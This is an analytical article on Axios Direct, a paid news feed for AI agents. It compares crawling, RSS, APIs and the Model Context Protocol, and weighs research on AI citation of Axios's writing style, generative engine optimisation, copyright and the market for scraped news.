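Axios has not disclosed any income from Axios Direct. The product can't have contributed much to the 2026 goal, because Axios planned to start selling it in the same month it reached the goal. Peterson described it as a way to keep revenue growing in 2027 and beyond. To add 10 percent to annual revenue of $100 million, Axios would need 200 customers paying $50,000 a year, or 20 paying $500,000.

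## How does a feed for AI differ from a web page?

A web page combines a story with the code a browser needs to display it. A feed for AI can leave out most of that code and add details a program needs, such as who may use the story and whether it has changed. Axios has published no technical specification for Axios Direct, so outsiders don't know how much its feeds leave out or add. VandeHei calls the feeds "clean", which could describe several formats.

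An agent can get a story in four main ways. It can crawl the page, read an RSS feed, call an API or connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to outside data.

### Crawling the page

A crawler requests a web page the same way a person's browser does and receives HTML, the code a browser uses to draw the page. The HTML contains the story along with menus, share buttons, advertising slots and scripts, so the agent's software has to find the story among them.

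A crawler finds a new story only when it next visits the site. If it checks every ten minutes, it will be five minutes late on average. Reading the page takes time too. TollBit, a marketplace where publishers sell content to AI companies, claims that scraping and processing a large HTML page can take over a minute, while its own structured version takes 0.25 seconds, according to Digiday's *How Time and others are rebuilding parts of the web*. That comparison uses something close to the worst case for scraping, and the wait between visits probably delays most crawlers more.

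A crawler normally sends a name with each request, but its operator can choose any name. The operator may also not be the final user of the content, since data brokers have built a business worth an estimated $1 billion by reselling scraped content, according to *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026).

Sites can post a file listing pages that crawlers should avoid, but a crawler can ignore it. Blocking works better, and a paywall stops anyone without a login, but a subscriber can still give an agent her password. *Le Monde*, the French daily, is experimenting with ways to detect whether an agent is acting for a paying subscriber. No one pays for a crawl unless the publisher has set up a charge for each one.

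### Reading RSS

An RSS file usually gives a headline, a summary, a link and a time for each item. It is small, so a program could check it every minute without downloading much data, though a feed can specify how long programs should wait between checks.

Most feeds are public, so the publisher can see the internet address and program name behind each request, but not which customer made it. Podcasters who charge for episodes identify subscribers by giving each one a private feed address. If a subscriber shares that address, the podcaster can switch it off, but may not notice the sharing for months.

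RSS has an optional copyright line but no standard field for stating what a program may do with the text. A newer standard, Really Simple Licensing, lets publishers state which stories an AI system can train on, which it can summarise or cite, and what payment is owed for them, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The standard sets out legal terms but doesn't stop a crawler that ignores them.

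### Calling an API

With an API, the customer's software might request all merger stories since 10 a.m. and receive records in a fixed layout, with no web page clutter to remove. The Associated Press supplies news to companies through APIs. Digiday reported that the AP has digitised and tagged five decades of its reporting and cleared the rights.

The software usually sends a key with each request. The key is a long password that the publisher issued to that customer. The publisher's server checks that the customer has paid and that the contract covers the requested stories, and either sends them or refuses. If a fund's subscription ends on 31 December, its key can stop working on 1 January. The key identifies the fund, but not which of its analysts or agents made the request.

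How quickly a story arrives depends on how often the software checks for new ones, unless the publisher also offers a connection that stays open. A hedge fund would want that connection, because it sends each story as it comes out.

The main drawback of APIs is that a developer has to read each one's instructions and write code to match. A fund that subscribes to eight services may need eight pieces of code, and has to fix the relevant one whenever a supplier changes its layout.

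### Connecting through the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is meant to reduce that work. Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, developed it as an open standard. The publisher runs an MCP server, and the agent's software includes an MCP client. The server lists its tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. A language model can read the list and choose a tool, even if no developer has written code for that publisher. The Audiencers' *Are machines our most valuable audience?* calls this "discoverability" and treats it as the main difference from a traditional API. An MCP server can also pass requests to an ordinary API behind it.

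With its July version, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) published a sample request in which an app uses a tool called "search" to look for otters. A fund's agent could use a similar tool to search for a company and get back stories in whatever layout the publisher chose.

The sample request also contains the app's name, "my-app", but a developer can type anything there. A paid service needs a stronger check. The rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification are optional, but if Axios used them, a first connection would go roughly like this:

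1. The fund's software requests a story, and the Axios server refuses and tells it where to get permission.
2. Someone at the fund logs in and approves the connection.
3. The software receives a digital pass that is valid only for the Axios server.
4. The software sends the pass with every request, and the server checks it every time.

A pass can cover only some of the content. If the fund has bought deal news and its agent asks for something else, the server can refuse the request and name the missing permission. The specification deals with permission rather than payment, so Axios would have to keep its own record of who had paid and give passes only to those customers.

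Axios might not know who is requesting its news. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that a connection can involve a user, several clients and servers, and other systems behind them. A request from an analyst might look the same as one from an agent working alone overnight.

An agent using MCP mostly gets news by requesting it. It can also open a stream that notifies it when something on the server changes, and then fetch the new version. That would suit a private equity firm's research assistant, but a hedge fund that needs to trade quickly would probably prefer a connection that sends the story itself.

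Many developers already build with MCP. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of MCP software kits, four times as many as earlier in the year. Computers often download them automatically, so the number of users is much smaller. Still, a fund's technology staff may well have used MCP before.

### One merger story in three forms

Northmoor Foods and Pike Lane Kitchens are the invented food companies from the Smart Brevity example. Suppose Axios publishes a scoop about their merger at 10:02 on a Monday morning, before the companies announce it. The reporter has swapped two digits, so the story gives the price as $430 million instead of $340 million. Axios corrects it at 10:47.

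A crawler that visits at 10:05 gets something like this, with many more lines before and after:

```html
<nav>Newsletters | Local | Pro | Events | Log in</nav>
<div class="ad-slot" data-size="970x250"></div>
<h1>Scoop: Northmoor Foods in talks to buy Pike Lane</h1>
<p>Northmoor Foods is in talks to buy Pike Lane Kitchens
for about $430 million, two people familiar with the
talks tell Axios.</p>
<div class="share">Email | Facebook | LinkedIn</div>
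<script src="page-tracking.js"></script>
```

The RSS item is much shorter, but it leaves out the sourcing, and the agent has to follow the link to find it:

```xml
<item>
  <title>Scoop: Northmoor Foods in talks to buy Pike Lane</title>
  <description>The price is about $430 million.</description>
  <link>address of the full story</link>
  <guid isPermaLink="false">northmoor-pike-lane</guid>
  <pubDate>Mon, 09 Nov 2026 10:02:00 EST</pubDate>
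</item>
```

A structured record puts each fact in its own field, and an API or an MCP server could deliver it. This record is only an illustration, and Axios Direct may look nothing like it.

| Field | First record | Corrected record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Story number | 48213 | 48213 |
| Buyer | Northmoor Foods | Northmoor Foods |
| Company for sale | Pike Lane Kitchens | Pike Lane Kitchens |
| Value | About $430 million | About $340 million |
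| Status | In talks | In talks |
| Sourcing | Two unnamed people familiar with the talks | Two unnamed people familiar with the talks |
| Time | 9 November 2026, 10:02 EST | 9 November 2026, 10:47 EST |
| Version | 1 | 2 (corrects the value in version 1) |
| Permitted use | Retrieval and internal summaries; no training | Retrieval and internal summaries; no training |

The status field lets a fund ignore talks and act only on signed deals. A good language model could work out the status from the article, but it would have to do so for every story, and a simpler program couldn't do it reliably. The record could also include each company's official identification number, so that programs don't confuse Northmoor Foods with the unrelated Northmoor Capital.

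The sourcing field would help with a problem that Nathalie Malinarich of the BBC described to Daudens in *Your journalism. Someone else's AI. Now what?* (2026). When an AI system passes on a story, she said, its audience might not see the brand, the context or "any of the editorial signals we wrap around content". Two unnamed people are weaker evidence than a press release, and a separate field makes that difference easy for software to detect. But an agent could still leave the sourcing out of its summary.

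Similarly, the permitted-use field lets the fund's software read what the contract allows, but it can't prevent an employee from copying the text into a training file.

Ordinary web pages already have some fields like these, in code that readers don't see. The header of VandeHei's October essay gives its author, its category and the times at which Axios published and last changed it. It also labels the essay "opinion: false", even though much of it is predictions. For its labels to be reliable, Axios would need to set rules, such as when "in talks" becomes "agreed", and get every reporter to apply them in the same way.

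### How the correction arrives

If a crawler copies an Axios story at 10:05 and Axios corrects a price in it and adds a note at 10:47, the copy has the wrong price until the crawler returns, which could be ten minutes later or never. Even then, the header may show only that something changed. VandeHei's essay, for example, has a modification time about two hours after its publication time, but nothing in the header identifies the change.

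To correct a price over RSS, Axios could edit the existing item or publish a new one. Some programs ignore an edit because they have already seen that item's identifier. They are more likely to pick up a new item, but may treat it as a second story and keep both prices. RSS has no standard field that marks one item as a correction of another. Many feeds also list only the most recent items, so a program that goes offline for a day can miss the correction.

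In the structured record, version 2 has the same story number as version 1, so the customer's software can replace the old price automatically. If the fund has tracked where its agent used the story, it can also find the three memos that mention $430 million.

The correction still has to reach the fund. An open API connection can send it at once, while a program that checks every five minutes may not receive it until 10:52. An MCP client can get a notification and fetch the new record. The server can also specify how long the client should treat its copy as fresh. If Axios set that to an hour, a client that didn't listen for notifications could keep using the wrong price until after 11.

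Connections can also fail, and the July version of the Model Context Protocol dropped the system for resending messages after a stream breaks (*Key Changes*, 2026). If the fund's connection fails at 10:46 and comes back at 10:48, its software may have missed updates and needs to recheck any story it is relying on. Even with a working connection, the fund could trade on the first price before the correction arrives, and no format can undo that trade.

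### What The Economist and People Inc. are building

The Economist is testing pages for AI agents to help sell subscriptions. According to Digiday's *The Economist prepares for a two‑track internet*, these are versions of text that is already free to read, mainly marketing copy and sales material for businesses. Agents get plain questions and answers instead of the glossy page that compares subscriptions for human readers. Josh Muncke, The Economist's vice-president of generative AI, said that more business buyers now start with ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so The Economist wants its products to appear in the chatbots' answers.

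These pages are a form of advertising for The Economist, so it has no reason to charge for them or check who reads them. Muncke said the company still had to think about which parts of its journalism should appear in such places. If it gives agents too much, fewer people may need to subscribe. Axios would face the same risk if it put Pro Deals stories on open pages for agents, but a feed that only paying customers can open avoids it.

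People Inc., which publishes *People* and other magazines, is closer to what Axios seems to have in mind. It first let some AI companies crawl its sites. It then put articles in Amazon S3 buckets (online storage folders), which made it easier to send updates and retract material. Now it is developing custom APIs, according to *People Inc. builds custom APIs for AI agents* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), a summary of Digiday's reporting. The APIs supply the article in Markdown, a plain text format with simple marks for headings and links, along with details such as the author and publication date. Jon Roberts, the chief innovation officer, called those details "trust signals that matter".

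People Inc. changed its method twice, and the first change gave it more control over text it had already supplied. But its APIs are unfinished, and Digiday's report didn't name customers or give a price. The APIs may also be a poor guide to what a fund needs, because a recipe can arrive a day late without costing anyone money and has no deal status to record.

Other publishers are trying different formats. *Forbes* is testing an MCP layer and Markdown versions of some product reviews. USA Today Co. is reformatting content for bots in the hope of winning licences (Guaglione, 2026, *USA Today Co. is reformatting content to attract more AI licensing deals*). Another large news publisher is trying WebMCP, a standard from Google and Microsoft that lets a website share structured data with agents directly. An executive there told Digiday that WebMCP could make bot traffic cheaper to serve, a saving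 for the publisher rather than the customer.

Scott Messer, a consultant to publishers, doubts that most of them should build for AI agents. He argued that doing so only costs publishers money if it brings no clicks, advertising or payment. Axios wants to solve that by charging an annual fee, but customers need a reason to pay it.

### Could cheaper reading pay for the feed?

One possible reason is the cost of reading web pages. Roberts said that 90 percent of an HTML page is "junk" to an agent, because it is there for the browser. AI companies usually charge by the token, the word fragment that a language model reads, so the junk adds to the bill. TollBit reports that converting pages to Markdown cuts tokens by 90 percent on average. Both companies have a reason to quote a high figure because they want to supply the cleaner version, but 90 percent is plausible for a short article on a busy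 page.

Suppose a fund's agent reads 1,000 pages a day, each 20,000 tokens long, for a total of 20 million tokens. If 90 percent of that is junk, the clean text would be only 2 million tokens. Prices vary widely between models, so the table uses three assumed prices rather than any company's current rate.

| Assumed price per million tokens | Full pages, per day | Clean text, per day | Saving per year |
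| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.25 | $5 | $0.50 | about $1,600 |
| $1 | $20 | $2 | about $6,600 |
| $5 | $100 | $10 | about $32,900 |

Even at $5 per million tokens, the saving wouldn't cover the invented $50,000 fee for a small fund. The fund would break even at about $7.60, and a large fund paying $500,000 would break even at about $76.

These estimates of the saving are high, because Axios probably publishes far fewer than 1,000 pages a day. If it published 100 stories a day and the agent read each one once, the saving at $1 per million tokens would be about $660 a year. Axios's articles are shorter than the assumed 2,000 tokens, since 300 words come to roughly 400 tokens, but cutting the clean text to 400 tokens would only raise the saving on 1,000 pages from 18 million tokens a day to 19.6 million.

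The fund can get most of the saving by using free software to remove menus and scripts before the model reads the page. Many agents already do this. The saving in the table is available only to a fund that has been sending whole pages to its model.

So the fee has to buy something else. Getting news sooner could be worth much more to a hedge fund than saving tokens, but only if the feed delivers it before Axios's own website does. If Axios publishes a scoop on a free page at the same moment, a program that checks the page every few seconds will get it nearly as fast.

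The rights to use a story are harder to get without paying for the feed. Cleaning up a web page doesn't give a fund permission to store the story for five years or quote it in a report to clients. For a large firm with cautious lawyers, that permission might be worth the fee even if the feed's text were identical to the website's.

Reliability is worth paying for if mistakes are expensive. A fund may care a great deal about getting the correction to the Northmoor price at 10:47, with a version number, and about having someone to call when the connection fails. TollBit says structured text could also reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), but Digiday gives no test results. Axios hasn't promised version numbers, a maximum delay or compensation for failures.

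### Can Axios take a story back?

A feed for retrieval keeps the story as separate text. The fund stores the story in a database, and the fund's agent looks it up when someone asks about Pike Lane. Once version 2 replaces version 1, the next answer can have the right price. If Axios withdraws the story, the fund can delete it, and if the fund cancels, Axios can stop sending new ones. The contract also has to cover copies that may survive in emails, memos and backups, but the fund at least knows what text to look for.

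A developer can't delete the Northmoor story from a trained model like a file, because its effect is mixed with the effects of all the other training data. One short story may leave hardly any trace, but a model is more likely to retain a claim that appears in a hundred stories, whether or not it is true. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the story, which would be far too expensive to correct one wrong price. The developer can instead train the model not to repeat the claim, but it is difficult to prove that nothing of the story remains.

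A correction can still help a trained model if the model also uses retrieval. If someone asked what Northmoor is paying, the model could fetch version 2 and answer from that. Without retrieval, the model has only what it learned in training, so sending its owner a corrected record does not change its answers.

Retrieval and training also suit different ways of charging. Retrieval happens one request at a time, so a publisher can count each use if the customer reports it. It is hard to count how often a trained model draws on a particular story, so a lump sum is more practical for training. People Inc. has a pay-per-use deal with Microsoft and a lump-sum deal with OpenAI. In Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal*, People Inc.'s chief executive, Neil Vogel, called the first "a la carte" and the second "all you can eat."

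An annual fee also suits retrieval better than training, because a fund that stops paying stops getting news. If Axios allowed training, a customer could cancel and keep a model that had already learned from several years of stories. Axios would need to charge for that lasting benefit at the start or require the customer to stop using the model after canceling.

Axios has already allowed OpenAI to train on its free coverage, so it may have little practical way to withdraw those stories from OpenAI's models. It could still keep the ability to withdraw its Pro Deals reporting by licensing it to funds for retrieval only.

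## Do AI systems favour the way Axios writes?

Axios executives say that Smart Brevity, the house style that puts the news first, works well with language models. ChatGPT cites Axios unusually often, but the evidence that the style is the reason is weak. Even a strong preference for the style would matter less in a paid feed than in free AI answers.

According to Press Gazette, Cameron said at a Cannes event in June that models often scrape "the top 30% of all content" and then move on, which suits Axios because it opens with what is new and why it matters. Axios's publisher, Nicholas Johnston, was more cautious. *Axios publisher says SEO is 'not the answer anymore'* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes him as saying that Axios should make its information "easy to ingest and consume by the LLMs", as it already does for people. He admitted that short stories hadn't always done well in ordinary search.

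VandeHei (2026) wrote in July, in *The digital world disruption*, that the format "works wonders with AI" and that Axios was among the publishers that leading models surface most. In his October essay, he credited both the format and an "expert-first approach", citing unnamed "third-party data".

### Where the data probably comes from

The most likely source is Muck Rack, which sells software to public relations teams. Muck Rack's *Generative Pulse* (2026), a press release from May, reported that Axios was among the three websites ChatGPT cited most in 13 of 17 industries. No other news outlet did this on any chatbot in the study. Axios HQ, the separate company that sells Smart Brevity software and training, used both this figure and the 30 percent claim to advertise a webinar, according to Ragan's *Cracking GEO* (2026).

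Axios's account of a June roundtable also includes a broader claim, from JPMorgan's head of communications, Michael Marinello, that Axios was the study's most-cited news source across major platforms. The press release doesn't fully support this, because its result for 13 industries covers only ChatGPT, and Axios had no similar result on Claude or Gemini.

Muck Rack analysed more than 25 million links in answers from those three chatbots to the kinds of questions consumers ask. It classed 84 percent of the links as earned media, which in public relations often means press coverage that a company didn't pay for. But Muck Rack also includes academic research, government sites, encyclopedias, social platforms and other companies' material, and it classed just 27 percent of the links as journalism. ChatGPT's top source was Wikipedia, Claude's was PubMed Central (an archive of medical papers)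 and Gemini's was Reddit.

Clare complained in *The 84% myth* that PR people use the larger figure to sell press coverage, and that the study left out Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. Dzugan and Zebian replied for Muck Rack in *What does 'earned' mean in the age of AI?* that the company had never said media relations drives 84 percent of AI visibility. They added that journalism also reaches AI answers indirectly. In a check of 489 large companies' Wikipedia pages, 60 percent of the references were to journalism. Both sides work for businesses that track AI visibility for clients.

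Journalism's share is smaller in other data. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), which covers more than 55,000 responses, reports that news made up 18.5 to 20.3 percent of citations from OpenAI's search models, 7.0 to 9.1 percent from Perplexity's, and 7.8 percent from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The share also depends on the questions asked. Muck Rack found that questions about industry trends produced journalism citations at more than twice the rate of how-to questions.

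### Why else might ChatGPT cite Axios?

Muck Rack counted citations to each website, which can't show why ChatGPT chose them. Besides writing style, another possible explanation is Axios's agreement with OpenAI, which lets ChatGPT use Axios's stories. When Axios covered an earlier edition of the Muck Rack study, it pointed out that most of the top outlets had partnerships with OpenAI. The agreement would help to explain why Axios does so well on ChatGPT in particular. If style were the main cause, Claude and Gemini should favour Axios too, unless their search tools work very differently.

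Familiarity with Axios may also make AI models more likely to cite it. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 158,099 AI answers to commercial questions over 90 days, then repeated the questions to see which pages ChatGPT's search returned. When two pages ranked equally in that search, the model had 1.6 times the odds of citing one from a website it would have recommended without searching. OpenAI can train on Axios's free stories, so its models may have learned a lot about Axios. Most of those stories also have no paywall, so search tools can read them easily.

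The "expert-first" part of VandeHei's explanation has some support. Pachal (2026) reports in *AI is changing which journalists matter to PR* that AI answers often favour a specialist on a narrow subject over a more famous outlet. An Axios reporter who covers one beat closely could benefit from that whatever format they write in.

Axios's position may have changed since May. *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported in October that government health, research and regulators' sites had risen in ChatGPT's US citation rankings. A month later, *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) reported that citations to major publishers had fallen by as much as 90 percent, although their Google rankings were stable.

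### Do models stop after the first 30 percent?

The 30 percent figure probably comes from Kevin Indig, a marketing adviser, though Cameron didn't name a source. In Search Engine Journal's *The Science Of How AI Pays Attention*, Indig examined 18,012 ChatGPT citations. For each one, he used software to look for the sentence on the page closest in meaning to the answer and record how far down it was.

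| Part of the page | Share of citations | Expected share if position made no difference | Actual share divided by expected share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 30 percent | 44.2 percent | 30 percent | 1.47 |
| Middle 40 percent | 31.1 percent | 40 percent | 0.78 |
| Last 30 percent | 24.7 percent | 30 percent | 0.82 |

The opening of a page is cited more than its length would predict, but 55.8 percent of the citations match text further down, so ChatGPT can't always stop after the first 30 percent. Search Engine Land reported a follow-up with about 98,000 citations, in which the part between 10 and 20 percent of the way down the page was cited most.

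These figures also do not show that moving a fact to the top would get more citations, because writers tend to put the main facts near the top and answers tend to be about the main facts. If a page gives the same fact twice, the software also has to estimate which sentence the model used.

If Cameron's claim were literally true, it would be bad for Axios. The invented Smart Brevity item about Northmoor Foods is 56 words long, so 30 percent is about 17 words, roughly the first sentence. A model that stopped there would have the buyer, the target and the price, but not why the merger matters or that regulators have until March to object.

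A model can easily read a whole Axios article. The search tool in one 2026 experiment supplied up to 10,000 characters of each page, or roughly 1,700 words, and most Axios articles have fewer than 300. Putting the news first should be more useful in a 5,000-word report, because the tool might cut off the end. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) lists cutting off text this way and poor ordering of content among the reasons pages are not cited.

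There is better evidence that position matters at an earlier stage, when software looks for pages to give the model. Many search systems use a dense retriever, a program that turns texts into lists of numbers and ranks them by how close they are in meaning to the question. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) tested the effect of position by moving only the relevant sentence within a document. The retrievers consistently scored the document higher when that sentence came at the beginning.

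This supports Axios, but the advantage may not last. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight models on documents with the relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end. Training on a balanced mix of the three cut the models' sensitivity to position by 56 to 87 percent. A search company could therefore remove much of the bias by changing its training data.

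### Do headings and lists help?

Selvam and Ghosh (2026) ran the closest test of something like Smart Brevity in *CITECHOICE*. They recorded an AI agent's web searches and picked 113 pairs of pages that supported the same fact. A model then rewrote one page from each pair in two ways, as continuous prose and as short paragraphs with headings and lists or a table. The agent's model answered the question again with each version, while everything else it had found stayed the same.

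The structured version got 0.50 more citations per answer than the prose version, which averaged 2.69. But the chance that the model would cite the page rose by only 4.5 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 10.4. Structure therefore seems to increase citations for a page the model is already using, but it is unclear whether it helps get the page into the answer. When Selvam and Ghosh repeated the same test, 15 percent of the decisions on whether to cite a page changed by chance.

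*What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) found no consistent benefit from formatting. The researchers gave six models two versions of a product review that differed in one respect, and recorded which version each model cited first. Across 252,000 trials, an organised layout did little better than dense paragraphs, and on some models it did slightly worse. Relevance to the question and a recent date made a large difference on every model. Recent dates give news sites an advantage, whatever their style.

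Most of the models also favoured confident wording over hedged wording, which could be a problem for a news company. "Northmoor will buy Pike Lane" might be cited more often than "Northmoor is in talks to buy Pike Lane", even though only the second is true before the companies sign.

Both experiments used pages chosen in advance, so they couldn't show whether style helps a search tool find a page. Chen and Koudas's live data covers that step. In their main sample, pages with a summary box had 20.9 percent more citations than pages without one. Among pages on the same website, the difference shrank to 6.9 percent, which could have been chance. Popular websites use summary boxes more, and they get more citations for other reasons too. Lists made no clear difference to citations.

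A close match to the questions people asked was more useful in a page's best paragraph than in its first. But all the page features together explained only 2.8 percent of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages on the same website. How often ChatGPT's search returned a page and how high it ranked the page explained 32 percent.

One result does favour the way Axios writes. Among pages that ranked equally in ChatGPT's search, the model was more likely to cite shorter ones and those with more headings. But most of the questions were about home internet service, and the test used a small version of OpenAI's model, so the result may not apply to news.

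*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) also found that an early summary helped pages get citations from ChatGPT. That analysis compared 229 pages that ChatGPT cited with 9,358 that it found but didn't cite. It was not an experiment, so the pages with summaries may have been better in other ways.

In *Think Before Writing*, Liu and Xu (2026) made pages in a test set more visible in answers from three AI systems by adjusting the pages' structure, content and language together. They found that the content of the whole document mattered more than isolated changes of wording. Companies that pay for a restructuring service may therefore gain some visibility, but the gain might come from adding useful facts rather than from Smart Brevity's labels.

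### Would a better citation record make the feed worth buying?

Nearly all of this research is about whether an AI system cites a page, not whether it reads the page correctly. A chatbot can link to the right Axios story and still get the price of a merger wrong. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that higher citation rates didn't come with higher accuracy.

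Models may make fewer mistakes with Smart Brevity because a short item has fewer numbers to mix up. Axios hasn't published a test of this, but it could run one cheaply by giving a model 100 merger stories in both styles and checking whether it gets the buyer, price and status right.

Citations matter even less to a customer of Axios Direct. The customer's software receives every story in the feed, so Axios doesn't need to beat other websites in a search. If the feed has separate fields for the buyer and the price in a deal, the customer's agent may hardly need the prose. If its licence allows, a fund could also ask a language model to turn another publisher's long article into short, labelled points. But a model can't recover details that Axios left out to keep a story short.

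Citations could also help Axios sell newsletters, events and advertising, as well as advice on how to get into AI answers. According to Abu-Fadel, Johnston asked whether a publisher would rather have a nickel each time a model uses its work or have the model name it. He thought being named might be worth more to a publisher that sells subscriptions. At a nickel each, a million citations would bring in $50,000, the same as the invented annual fee for one small fund.

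### Selling visibility

The industry calls this work generative engine optimisation, or GEO, by analogy with search engine optimisation. Pachal reports that valuations in the industry have passed $1 billion. Muck Rack now gives journalists and outlets badges based on how often AI cites them, and its rival Cision has a similar dashboard. At the June roundtable that Axios reported, Marijke Shugrue of the energy company PSEG said her team writes one version of a story for people and another for bots.

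Axios is using its own record to sell a service that restructures an organisation's material so that language models can use it more easily. VandeHei wrote in July that Axios was working with companies to see if they could get similar results, and Cameron was discussing the same thing with advertising partners in Cannes. Axios has not published a price or any results for the service.

Time shows people its normal website but sends bots to a stripped-down Markdown version, its chief operating officer, Mark Howard, told the Cannes event. Time now makes sponsored content for brands and puts it on the bot pages, Press Gazette reported. It is also working on a data product that it won't publish on the web, which Howard described as "just marketing to the bots". He expects demand to grow because bots increasingly inform purchases and can make some themselves. Future, a magazine publisher, launched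 a service in February that uses its brands' prominence in AI answers to promote advertisers.

It's unclear how well sponsored content works. Paid and advertorial material made up only 0.3 percent of the links in the Muck Rack study, which could be because AI systems avoid it or because there is relatively little of it on the web. The count also depends on recognising paid material, which is harder if a bot page doesn't label it.

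This business could conflict with Axios's sale of vetted news. Suppose Northmoor pays Axios to restructure Northmoor's website for language models, and a fund buys Axios Direct to follow what Northmoor is doing. Axios would be earning money from both the subject of a story and a customer who relies on it. If the restructuring works, a chatbot asked about the merger might also give Northmoor's account instead of an independent report.

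News companies have always covered some of their own advertisers. They deal with this by keeping sales staff away from the newsroom and labelling advertisements. But an AI system may drop the label when it summarises a page, so the person reading the summary wouldn't see it. And if only bots visit a page, readers and rival reporters are less likely to notice a misleading claim.

VandeHei defends the service by saying that Axios is helping organisations reduce misinformation about their work and products. The organisations restructure their own content, so Axios doesn't have to change its journalism. This is a good defence when the facts are simple. If a chatbot gives the wrong date for a food recall, a clear page from the manufacturer could correct it. The defence is weaker when the company has a reason to leave something out. Northmoor's page could describe the merger accurately without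 mentioning that two factories will close.

Axios could protect the feed by keeping sponsored material out of it and telling subscribers which companies in the news also buy its visibility services. It hasn't said whether it will do either.

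## Will businesses pay for news that AI can often get free?

Some businesses will probably pay, but mainly to get the news early and have clear permission to use it. News is hard to sell on its own because nobody owns the facts in a story, other outlets can repeat an Axios scoop within minutes, and a fund can buy a scraped copy for a few cents.

### Who owns the facts?

US copyright law protects the wording of a story but not its facts. On that basis, the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that a publisher could copy names and numbers from a rival's telephone book, even though the rival had done the work of collecting them. Once Axios reports that Northmoor Foods is in talks to buy Pike Lane Kitchens for about $340 million, any outlet can report the talks in its own words, and a language model can mention them in an answer.

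Axios has less to protect than most publishers because its stories are short. A magazine article about the merger might include scenes and descriptions that a competitor couldn't copy. The invented Smart Brevity item has 56 words, mostly about who is buying what and for how much, so a one-line summary can capture most of its value while using hardly any of its wording.

American courts once gave news agencies some extra protection. In 1918 the Supreme Court stopped a rival of the Associated Press from taking the AP's war reports and selling them to its own newspapers. That "hot news" rule is now very narrow. A lower court ordered the website Theflyonthewall.com to wait until half an hour after the market opened before reporting investment banks' stock recommendations, which the banks had meant for their clients. In 2011 a federal appeals court overturned that order and let the site go on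 reporting them.

An Axios story stays exclusive only until competitors report it. Bloomberg and Reuters routinely relay other outlets' scoops to their own subscribers, with credit. If the Axios feed delivers the Northmoor story at 10:02 and Bloomberg relays it at 10:04, a fund that subscribes to both gets the news only two minutes earlier by paying for Axios.

An AI company that copies wording has a weaker legal position. Pachal reports that in the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the US Department of Justice argued that training is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. But the department conceded that an AI answer reconstructing an original work might not qualify. That would leave publishers with more to sell for retrieval than for training, though the case was far from over in October.

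### The trade in scraped news

Companies such as Exa, Tavily and Firecrawl copy web pages and sell the text to other businesses. Digiday's *Another AI threat emerges for publishers* describes a report by Matthew Scott Goldstein, a media analyst, that identified 21 of these vendors and more than 70 paying customers, including IBM, Salesforce, PwC and the law firm Latham & Watkins. Goldstein said finance companies use the vendors for news and information, so some of the firms Axios wants to reach may already be paying for news without paying a publisher.

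He found the customers on the vendors' own websites. A listing suggests that someone at the company has used the service, but not that the company bought news articles. Such lists can also be wrong or easy to misread. Digiday later updated its article to clarify that Dow Jones is not a customer of Diffbot, another scraping company.

Goldstein's estimate that the trade is worth $1 billion is even less certain. He took the figure from Mordor Intelligence, a market research firm, according to Digiday's *New data shows publishers face growing AI bot, third-party scraper activity*. But Mordor was measuring web scraping of every kind. *The State of Web Scraping 2026*, Sharma's post for the scraping company PromptCloud, gives Mordor's estimate as $1.03 billion and lists uses such as checking competitors' prices and air fares. GII Research's *Web Scraping Global Market Report* gives a similar total,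 $0.99 billion for 2025, and also links the market's growth to pricing and online shopping. If news were a tenth of the total, which is a guess, the trade in scraped news would be worth about $100 million a year.

Goldstein argues that publishers don't need to create demand, because these companies have already shown that they will pay. But they are paying for scraping, which is cheap. Digiday reports that TollBit, a content marketplace, found advanced scraping services charging up to $22 per 1,000 pages, or 2.2 cents a page. At that rate, if Axios published 100 stories a day, a fund could buy one copy of each for about $800 a year. A fund that will pay $800 may not pay anything close to the hypothetical $50,000 fee for a small fund.

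Scraping costs more if the fund wants the news quickly. Checking one page every ten seconds, at the same 2.2 cents each time, would cost about $69,000 a year. The fund could run its own crawler for much less, but Axios could try to block it.

Blocking doesn't always work. Digiday reports that about 30 percent of the AI scrapes in TollBit's data ignored a site's instructions not to scrape, and that some scrapers obtained full articles from behind paywalls. Stories also leak through partners. Digiday's *From ad tech tax to AI data brokers* describes publishers that protect their own websites but find their articles on portals that carry their feeds. Each Axios Direct customer could also leak stories, so the contract would need to ban resale.

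### Did AI companies pay Wikipedia?

Some AI companies eventually paid for Wikipedia content that they could get free. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, has offered a paid API since 2021. According to Columbia Journalism Review, AI companies kept scraping the site without paying, which put a heavy load on its servers, and Wikipedia began to win licensing agreements only after it complained in public. Google was an exception and became a customer in 2022. In January 2026 the foundation also named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners.

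Wikipedia's text is free for anyone to reuse under an open licence, so these companies are paying mainly for fast, reliable delivery. This is encouraging for Axios in one way, because it suggests that a fund might also pay for a better way to get news.

But AI companies read Wikipedia in enormous quantities, and public criticism embarrassed them. A fund that reads 100 short stories a day hardly needs a special feed, and Axios might never notice it scraping. Axios's best protection may be that many of the likely buyers already subscribe to Pro Deals, so unlike anonymous scrapers, they have signed a contract and have a relationship with Axios to lose.

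### What a scraper can't sell

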